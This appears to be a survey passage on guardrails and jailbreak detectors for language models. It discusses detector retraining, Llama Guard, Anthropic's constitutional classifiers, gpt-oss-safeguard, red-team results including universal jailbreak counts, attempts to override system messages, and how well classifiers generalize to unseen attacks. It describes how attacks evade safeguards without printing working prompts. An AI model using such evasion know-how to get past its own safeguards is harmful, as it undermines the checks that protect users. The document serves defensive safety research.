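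They also kept some families of attack out of training, which Peng and colleagues had not done. These attacks got past the earliest saved guardrail 54% of the time and the last one 26% of the time. When the generator never gained new disguises, they got past the last guardrail 49% of the time. Training on varied attacks can therefore help against techniques the guardrail has not seen, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, even though nobody had revised them in response to the guardrail.

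### Attacks in the order they appeared

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested detector updates on jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023. They combined 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 harmless messages from WildChat and arranged them by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

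They then retrained the detector every week on all the messages so far. People labelled only the first month of messages, and the detector labelled the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels instead gave no better result.

The method works because these attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts reuse 76 templates with different forbidden questions, and the detector still recognized most new templates well enough to label them. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods absent from the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had obtained harmful replies. It would have labelled the rest harmless and then been trained on those labels.

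Retraining also made the detector slightly worse when people had labelled only one week of messages. It caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the messages didn't help either. The detector then caught 97.8%, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all of them, so the easy examples were worth keeping, as they were in Sangfor's gambling round.

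To find attacks that the detector misses, Piet and colleagues examine how a prompt affects a model. When a message produces a harmful reply, their monitor replaces its forbidden question with ten others. If the rest of the prompt still elicits at least five kinds of harm, the monitor treats it as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods. It is too slow to run on every message, but it could supply confirmed examples for the next update.

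### Updating without retraining

Some updates, such as adding examples to Class-RAG's library, do not change the model's weights. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail at Uber that gives a language model a written list of the requests a customer assistant may handle. They reworded the list once after studying the guardrail's mistakes. The share of messages it wrongly approved fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the share it wrongly blocked stayed near 3.7%. The messages include both attacks and harmless requests outside the assistant's job. The model cannot forget in the usual sense because its weights do not change, but new wording can still alter decisions that were correct before. Pal and colleagues therefore also checked the revision on held-out examples.

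## Written rules with and without examples

Written rules, such as those in Uber's guardrail, can cover requests that nobody has sent yet. But they tend to be vague about borderline cases, which examples can clarify. Few researchers have given a classifier the same rules with and without examples to test how much the examples add.

### Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard is an early guardrail whose rules are written in its prompt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) built it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on about 10,500 labelled prompts and replies. The guardrail's prompt has four parts: the task (judging either the user's message or the model's reply), a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the answer format. The score comes from the first token of the answer, as in OpenGuardrails.

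A model that always sees the same list of categories in training could memorize it and ignore the prompt. Meta therefore changed the list from one training example to the next. Sometimes it removed categories that the message did not violate and kept the label. At other times it removed every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary would be labeled unsafe if the prompt listed criminal planning, and safe if it did not.

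Inan and colleagues tested this flexibility on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy, which Llama Guard had not been trained on.

| Classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not adapted | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| The same, with 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation classifier | 0.856 |

The examples raised the score by 0.025, more than twice as much as the new categories did. They included harmless messages that resemble violations, which may have helped the model distinguish the two under OpenAI's policy. But the model scored nearly as well with no adaptation, so the two policies probably overlap a great deal, leaving little room for either rules or examples to improve the score. The 0.025 gain is also about as large as the variation Li and colleagues found between different sets of examples,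 although they used a different metric, accuracy.

Examples also helped Llama Guard name the category of a violation. Llama Guard's own list of categories, unlike OpenAI's, does not separate hateful statements from hateful calls for violence.

Llama Guard can also be adapted by fine-tuning. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, it needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it, which suggests that learning one policy makes the next easier to learn.

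These tests measure agreement with a policy, not resistance to attack. In AdaptiveGuard's test, Llama Guard missed most encoded prompts. Meta has since released Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, including a version of Llama Guard 3 that also accepts images.

### Turning a written list into training data

Anthropic uses written rules mainly to produce training examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed content. In their list for chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes school chemistry and common medications. They build the classifiers as follows:

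1. A language model trained to help with any request writes requests for the items on both sides of the list, along with replies.
2. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Automated rewriting multiplies the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes two classifiers on the results and on a pool of ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's input. The other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

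Developers can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and generating new data, even if they have never seen an attack on that subject. But the rewriting step, which covers disguises, relies partly on jailbreak techniques that people have already found. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept some techniques and rewriting methods out of training and used them to make 5,681 test prompts. The guarded model refused over 95% of these prompts.

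One written rule for the classifier is to flag any conversation in which someone tries to establish a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. This rule covers codes nobody has used before, which labelled examples might not, but it also blocks harmless puzzles.

Training data based on the allowed side of the list improved detection by over 40%, even though the comparison classifiers also trained on the pool of ordinary harmless text. These harmless examples help catch attacks because developers set the threshold to limit false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold, which lets more attacks through.

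### Adding examples to written criteria

Sharma and colleagues also tested how much examples add to written rules in a prompt. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, a detailed description of what to flag, then added increasing numbers of labelled examples. They drew these from the synthetic training data, half harmful and half harmless, and used only cases the model had misjudged with the description alone.

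More examples generally improved detection at a fixed false positive rate, so even a strong model with detailed rules could benefit from them. Randomly chosen examples might have helped less, because the model would already have classified many of them correctly.

The prompted classifier still did worse than the fine-tuned classifiers, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the fine-tuned classifiers learned from far more data than fits in a prompt, so the comparison cannot show how much of their advantage came from fine-tuning itself.

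The researchers assumed that a system can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, so giving the prompted classifier 32 examples would take no more computation per message than giving it none. A filter like Class-RAG could not save as much computation this way, because its examples change with every message.

### Red teaming the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues report on two systems whose results are easy to confuse.

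| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Tested with | Human attackers, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
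| Added computation | Not reported | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 actively took part, and they submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

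However, a service that refuses 44% of ordinary messages would be nearly useless. The later version is practical, but the human attackers never tried to break it. Its refusal rate is also low overall, but it makes more mistakes for some users. It wrongly flagged 26% of the advanced chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of easier ones from another test.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of a version of the 2025 design with practical thresholds. They took an average of 27 hours each to find. The 2025 design checked replies without the user's messages, so its successor checks each reply together with the conversation.

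This increased the system's compute by about 50%, which the researchers then reduced by checking in two stages. In the final version, a linear probe checks every conversation. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. For a model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token.

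The probe sends the most suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Here z is a score before it is converted to a probability. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Training the probe raised a problem with the labels. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently, and the probe should not learn to flag the opening. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in training:

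w_t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

A position with an average score of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

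| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of live traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Reply read in context | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is too little data to rank it. At the rate for the two-stage design without a probe, attackers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, so finding one is not evidence of an improvement. At the rate for the 2025 design, they would find 3.7 on average, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

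Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design without a probe. Experts outside that programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The reduction in computation is much clearer. The final version needs about 1/40 as much computation as the design that reads replies in context, and about 1/29 as much as the 2025 design. The improvement in refusals is small, from 0.073% in the researchers' own version of the 2025 design to 0.05%. It looks larger in their comparison because they use the 0.38% reported in 2025.

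All four designs learned from synthetic data based on a constitution. The differences between them therefore come from the input each classifier receives and how it computes its score, not from better rules or examples.

### Policies supplied at run time

Anthropic has to retrain its classifiers when the list changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, called 120b and 20b after their approximate size in billions of weights, that take a developer's policy as input along with the content. They reason about how the policy applies before classifying the content, and the developer can change the policy without retraining them.

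OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria, and four to six short labelled examples, even though the model can read the rules. The examples should be close to the line between allowed and forbidden content, with some on each side. In a sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, asking why a viral challenge is dangerous is allowed, but urging someone to try it is forbidden. Both messages mention the same challenge, so the pair shows that the label does not depend on the topic alone.

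Qiu and colleagues found that a prompt containing only tricky examples can make a small model worse at ordinary cases. Written criteria and a larger model may reduce that risk, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) does not compare policies with and without examples. Examples also lengthen a policy, and in OpenAI's early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the models could handle about 10,000.

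OpenAI's main test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy.

| Model | Correct on all policies (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1 |

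These scores look poor partly because the test is strict. A model with an independent 86% chance of judging each of five policies correctly would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training the models to apply written policies added 12 to 14 points.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the internal version of its reasoning model checks, much as Anthropic uses its probe.

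Like Llama Guard 2, the gpt-oss-safeguard models may follow instructions in the content they are judging. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, a user tried to override the system message, the part of the prompt that the developer controls. The larger model kept to the system message 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the original gpt-oss models. The test did not involve classification, but the same conflict could arise there because the developer puts the policy in the system message and the content to be judged in the user's message.

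### Examples combined with safety prompts

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* compares two safety prompts, one that gives the protected model a role and one that states a task. The researchers added three example exchanges to each, either ordinary factual questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They then applied six jailbreak methods to 520 harmful instructions.

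With ordinary examples, the share of safe replies reportedly rose by 2.0% on average for the role prompt and fell by 6.6% for the task prompt. The results for individual models are less consistent.

| Model (change in safe replies, percentage points) | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | −9.7 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | −21.2 |
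| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| Average of all five | +0.1 | −6.6 |

The published averages cover different sets of models. The 6.6% loss for task prompts includes the reasoning model, but the researchers describe the 2.0% gain for role prompts as an average without it. Even without that model, the role-prompt gains in the table average only 1.4 points. Across all four of the study's test collections, examples lowered safety by 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 with the task prompt. The benefit to role prompts is therefore doubtful. The loss for task prompts is better supported, but more than half of the 6.6 points comes from Qwen 7B.

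The researchers suggest that examples of a well-behaved assistant strengthen the role, while examples added to a task prompt draw attention away from the instruction. Leaving aside the user's message, if attention were spread evenly, an instruction of L tokens followed by F tokens of examples would get a share of L/(L + F). Adding 90 tokens of examples to a 30-token instruction would cut the instruction's share from all of the attention to a quarter.

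But this calculation applies equally to the role prompt, which is about as long and also comes first. The researchers argue that examples push the task instruction into the middle of the prompt, where models tend to overlook it, but they describe putting both kinds of instruction before the examples.

The researchers also argue that refusals did more damage than ordinary examples because they were longer. With the task prompt, refusals did lower safety more on average, by 8.7 points. But the one refusal exchange they print is slightly shorter than the ordinary one, and two of the five models lost more safety with ordinary examples. The researchers never measured attention or varied the number of examples, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses. They also tried only one wording of each prompt, and both wordings tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the difference between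 the prompts may come from the wording rather than from the distinction between roles and tasks.

Llama Guard's prompt also states a task, yet examples improved its results, possibly because they demonstrated that task, whereas a question about the capital of France does not demonstrate refusing. However, irrelevance cannot fully explain the difference, because the refusal examples were relevant and did more damage on average. A developer would have to test the examples with the prompt and model in use.

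### Deployed safeguards compared

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. The harmful requests concerned cybersecurity, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

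| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

None of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, which suggests that fewer than about one in 500 similar attacks would. The result is much weaker evidence about new techniques, because all the building blocks of these attacks were already public. FAR.AI also left out more complex attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

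The comparison covers whole systems, which can include a model's own training to refuse as well as separate classifiers. FAR.AI attributes the two strong results to several independent layers of protection, but its totals do not show how much each layer contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model with individual layers switched off. Sharma and colleagues did this for their 2025 prototype, using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack it. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in that system, but there are no such figures for the four models that FAR.AI compared.

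## Whether in-context learning generalizes further than fine-tuning

In 2020, Brown and colleagues suggested that a prompted model should generalize better than one fine-tuned on narrow data, because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Finished guardrails differ in their models, data and layers of protection, so comparing them cannot settle the question. Other researchers have instead given the same model the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Prompting mostly did better when the model had to draw conclusions from facts, but fine-tuning usually did at least as well when the model had to recognize a pattern from examples, which is closer to a filter's job.

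### One set of facts, given two ways

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

For fine-tuning, the researchers put each of 100 such comparisons into ten training examples with different openings, such as "Did you know that". The fine-tuned model then answered questions without those examples in its prompt. For in-context learning, they placed the training set in the prompt, before the question. In both cases, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

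Prompting did better than fine-tuning on a test of whether a model can reverse a comparison. A person who knows that femp are more dangerous than glon also knows that glon are less dangerous than femp. Fine-tuning on the first sentence teaches the model to continue "femp are more dangerous than" with "glon", but gives it no practice at producing "femp" after "glon". When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both names while it answers.

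In-context learning beat fine-tuning by a much larger margin on a test about fictional celebrities. The training data named a person first, such as Daphne Barrington, and then described her as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and offered four names. The model with the training data in its prompt was nearly always right, while the fine-tuned model was nearly always wrong, although guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model picked those names whatever the question. Its low score therefore reflects this learned shortcut as well as a failure to infer the name from the description.

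A filter could have the same weakness. Suppose a maintainer learns that forgers advertise fake passports as "blue tickets". Fine-tuning the filter on the sentence "Forgers call fake passports blue tickets" trains it to predict "blue tickets" from "fake passports", but the advertisements mention only blue tickets, so the filter would have to make the reverse inference. Putting the sentence in the filter's prompt would probably work better.

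### Where the advantage shrank

The researchers also built a larger dataset from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The fine-tuned model got some reversals right on this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are birds if it was also trained on "eagles have wings". Guards are usually trained on many related examples of an attack, so they may be less brittle than the celebrity test suggests.

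Prompting hardly helped when the training data gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. It also did much worse on the celebrity test after the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including ones that required combining two facts. This matters for filters, which often run on models about this size.

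The two methods were also less closely matched on the largest datasets, where the prompted model saw only an eighth of the documents because it performed worse with longer prompts. Many facts appeared in several documents, so it probably saw more than an eighth of the facts.

A further experiment, closer to learning from labelled examples, used an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, in which 35^x becomes x^35 and "sin" becomes "meep". The model saw a few worked examples and had to rewrite new expressions. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, such as four or eight, but fine-tuning improved steadily as the number grew, while prompting stayed about the same. The test expressions combined parts that the model had seen only in other combinations, and it handled them about as well as familiar combinations. A jailbreak that joins two known tricks,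 such as role-play and a code, poses a similar problem, although a guard must judge the result instead of applying a rule to it.

### Writing out the conclusions

Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They showed a language model each training sentence and asked it to state what followed. From the fact about femp, for example, it would infer that "glon are less dangerous than femp". They also put the whole training set in a prompt and asked the model for conclusions that linked one document to the others. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the original text plus these conclusions worked about as well as prompting, and on many of the other tests it worked better.

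The extra sentences only spell out what the original sentences about femp and glon imply, so the model can learn it directly. Some of them also state the answer to a test question.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate sets of invented facts and wrote out conclusions for only one, to test whether the benefit of adding conclusions would extend to the other. The model learned the added conclusions but did not learn to draw conclusions itself, so it did no better on the other set than after ordinary fine-tuning.

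Similarly, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models that had learned to answer reversed questions seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, rather than as one fact they could use in either direction.

Proliferation trains a guard on a thousand imitations of one jailbreak. It resembles this use of written-out conclusions because the imitations spell out what the original attack implies about other forbidden requests. If the resemblance holds, their benefit should fade quickly for attacks they do not cover. Sangfor's guardrail is consistent with this, since it learned to detect each threat mainly from examples of that threat.

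Training a model to reason before it answers had a broader effect. After Chaudhry and colleagues rewarded the model for correctly answering questions about one set of facts, it also did better on the other set. It learned to recall several facts and combine them. Pure reversals, which no other fact could help with, remained hard. The model sometimes solved them by listing celebrities and checking each against the description, but it still did far worse than with the facts in its prompt. A guard that reasons could perhaps make wider use of what it learned in training, but it would be slower.

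### Patterns in an invented language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested pattern recognition instead of facts. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Part of one language works like this, with simpler names for the rules:

```
A becomes  3 1    or  1 2 3
B becomes  6 5    or  6 4 5
C becomes  8 7    or  9 8 7
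D becomes  B C A  or  C A B
```

A program might start from D, choose B C A and then produce 6 5 8 7 3 1. Further rules join such pieces into strings of about 50 tokens. The researchers gave between 1 and 1,024 strings, without any instructions, to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They then checked whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new correct strings than to strings with one symbol added, removed or replaced. They scored the models by ROC AUC, where 0.5 means guessing.

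In most comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning, the model may have read a public test during its original training, which can help one method more than the other. The invented languages here avoid this problem because a program generates new strings from rules that mean nothing outside the experiment, so the models have no earlier knowledge of them. The researchers can also check every string against the rules and move the test away from the training data by changing one rule at a time. This lets them measure the distance between training and test data more exactly than anyone can measure the distance between two jailbreaks.

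When the test strings followed the same rules as the examples, fine-tuning worked better than prompting in most models. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for the Qwen family. Three models of about 7 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama 2 families, did nearly as well with prompting as with fine-tuning.

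The researchers then changed between one and five of the language's rules. Fine-tuning lost its lead on these altered languages, where the two methods scored about the same. Both did well only on the language with a single changed rule. In the terms used for attacks, both methods handled new instances and close variants but did not generalize much beyond them.

### The limit of 32 demonstrations

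Ghosh and colleagues ranked the models' in-context ability using at most 32 strings because that many fit in the context windows of all 18 models. At 50 tokens each, 32 strings take up about 1,600 tokens, and some of the models accept only about 2,000. The fine-tuning scores above 0.99 came from far more strings, so they aren't directly comparable to the prompting scores. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still scored higher in most models, but its lead was smaller when there were few strings.

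A higher limit would have helped the Llama 2 and Opt models more than others, because they could still have improved when they ran out of space. Models with long contexts stopped improving as the researchers added strings, up to 1,536, and got worse as their contexts filled up. Adding more examples to a filter's prompt may therefore stop helping well before the prompt is full.

A limit of 32 is realistic for someone with a handful of examples of a new attack. But real attacks can be much longer than 50 tokens, so a few of them could fill much of the prompt, as with the few-shot guard.

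Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. When the researchers replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in training data but kept the same rules, Qwen2.5 7B did much worse with prompting, while fine-tuning was hardly affected. The nonsense names in the celebrity test caused a similar drop. Attackers often use odd characters and codes, so a guard that relies on demonstrations may learn least from examples of those attacks.

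### Why the comparisons disagree

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could draw conclusions from facts, whereas Ghosh and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a string fits a pattern. A model can learn a pattern directly from repeated examples, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make it practise reversing a fact. The models also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used models without instruction training, none of which had more than 13 billion weights, and the smaller Gemini model was weak at in-context learning too. A larger model might have narrowed the gap.

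Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on MNLI, an English test much like the entailment tasks given to GPT-3. Fine-tuning did better whether the test passages came from the same genre as the examples or a different one. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to text classification, and its result agrees with the finding that the fine-tuned guard outperformed the few-shot guard on jailbreak variants. But MNLI dates from 2018, and the researchers suspect that at least one model was trained on it. A change of genre may also be a small shift, since it hardly affected the comparison.

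*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that prompting generalizes broadly. In a large set of experiments that accounted for memorization and prompt wording, models relied on regularities in their prompts and had trouble with unseen tasks. They were especially sensitive to changes in the data when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gains from reasoning in the Gemini experiments came from special training, so a developer should not expect the same gains from merely asking a guard to reason first.

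### When a model learns a general method

A model can use demonstrations of a new task only if its earlier training taught it some way to do so. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied how varied that training must be. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on nothing but number problems. Each task is a hidden list of weights w, and the model sees pairs of an input x and an output

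y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

With only two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, the input (1, 2) would give 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. After seeing up to 50 pairs, the model has to predict the output for a new input.

The researchers treated each task as a point on a sphere and trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole. An angle of 90° covers one hemisphere, and 180° covers the whole sphere. They then tested the models on tasks from the whole sphere, including those near the opposite pole.

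Models trained on a range of less than about 120° did well on tasks inside that range and worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on a wider range did about equally well on every task, even the most distant ones. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°, as did having the model assign one of two labels instead of predicting a number. Making the model deeper did not change the threshold.

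These are wide ranges. A 120° cap covers three quarters of a globe and about 94% of the ten-dimensional sphere in the main experiment. Still, the farthest tasks were about 60° from any training task, so the models must have learned to do more than pick the nearest one.

The number of training tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from ranges of different widths. Models trained on too few tasks memorized them and failed on new ones, even within the range. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within that range but not outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide range learned a general method that also worked outside their training range.

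One advantage of narrow training was that, within the range they were trained on, the specialized models made better predictions from very few examples than ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers. A guard trained on one family of attacks might likewise need fewer examples to recognize a new attack in that family, but be of little use against other families.

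The experiment supports training guards on many different techniques. Qi and colleagues did this and improved detection of families they had held out of training. The experiment doesn't show how many techniques are enough, because there is no known way to tell whether a collection of jailbreaks covers the equivalent of 30° or 130°.

Every task in the main experiment also has the same form, a weighted sum. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-2 model on other mathematical functions, with less hopeful results. The model struggled with unfamiliar functions and tended to apply one from its earlier training instead. If guards behave this way, demonstrations of a truly new attack may only steer them towards the most similar technique in their training.

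Goddard and colleagues note that the kind of change also matters. Other teams found that transformers, the type of model used here, often failed when the inputs came from a different distribution or when the relation between inputs and outputs changed. A new disguise changes the inputs, and a revised moderation policy changes which label is correct. Success on new tasks of a familiar form is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle either change.

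### Inputs that fit none of the categories

A model that cannot classify an unfamiliar input might still recognize that the input is unfamiliar. *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt) tested this with customer requests. For example, a travel agency's assistant may know the categories "booking flight" and "paying fee" and then receive a question about a bank statement.

The study used three public datasets with 64 to 150 categories and hid some of the categories from the classifiers. It kept five labelled examples for each remaining category. Each prompt included the five of these examples most similar to the input, much as Class-RAG retrieves its references. The four language models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

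The researchers compared two kinds of prompt. With an implicit prompt, the model names the request's category or answers "unknown". With an explicit prompt, it decides only whether the request is an outlier, so a system needs another prompt to choose the category. When a fifth of the categories were hidden, the implicit prompts had higher precision and the explicit ones found more of the unknown requests. The explicit prompt without examples of unknown requests had the best recall and F1.

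Adding five examples of unknown requests made little difference with the implicit prompt, probably because the examples were about different topics and had nothing in common except that they were not on the list. A model may wrongly treat them as one more category.

The next comparison used the implicit prompt without such examples and was between the majority vote of the language models and that of three traditional few-shot classifiers, which reject a request when their confidence is low.

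| Requests (%) | Both groups right | Only language models right | Only traditional classifiers right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a known category | 84.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| From a hidden category | 19.4 | 22.6 | 18.6 | 39.4 |

The language models correctly classified 93% of requests from known categories but only 42% of those from hidden ones. They usually assigned an unfamiliar request to a familiar category. The explicit prompt would probably have caught more of the unfamiliar requests, but with more false alarms.

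The two groups missed different requests. A system that treated a request as unknown whenever either group did would catch about 61% of the hidden categories and wrongly reject at most 15% of the requests from known categories. Grote and colleagues did not test this combination, but they suggest sending disagreements to a person.

A guardrail could use the same idea for messages that match neither its harmless examples nor its known attacks. Many guards can output only "safe" or "unsafe", so they cannot mark a message as unfamiliar. As with AdaptiveGuard, though, most messages marked unknown in live traffic would probably be harmless. The requests in this study were also short, averaging 7 to 12 words, and the language models may have seen the public datasets in training.

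### Random changes and chosen ones

None of these experiments included an attacker. A program altered the strings in the invented languages at random, and the customers in the Karlsruhe data were not trying to be misunderstood. An attacker would search for alterations that fool the detector, and two detectors with the same average score can differ greatly in how easy their mistakes are to find. So although prompting and fine-tuning performed equally well on the altered languages, they may not resist an attacker equally well.

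## Testing attack detectors on datasets they have never seen

Researchers can't change real attacks one rule at a time, as they can with the invented languages, but they can leave one collection of attacks out of training and test a detector on it. Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, did this with public datasets. Detectors that looked almost perfect in ordinary tests made many more mistakes on a dataset left out of their training.

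These detectors learned from around 100,000 prompts each, so they are not few-shot classifiers. The finding is still relevant to small example sets, because more prompts did not solve the problem. A detector can treat features of a particular source as signs of an attack, and a handful of examples often comes from a single source.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include business emails and everyday questions.

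Each detector is a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, and uses a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message.

In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin mixed all the prompts, split them into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore appeared in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. (Two similar datasets counted as one here, which left 17.)

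| Model that the probe reads | ROC AUC, cross-validation | ROC AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between cross-validation and held-out scores, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, a randomly chosen harmless prompt outscored a randomly chosen attack 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on held-out datasets.

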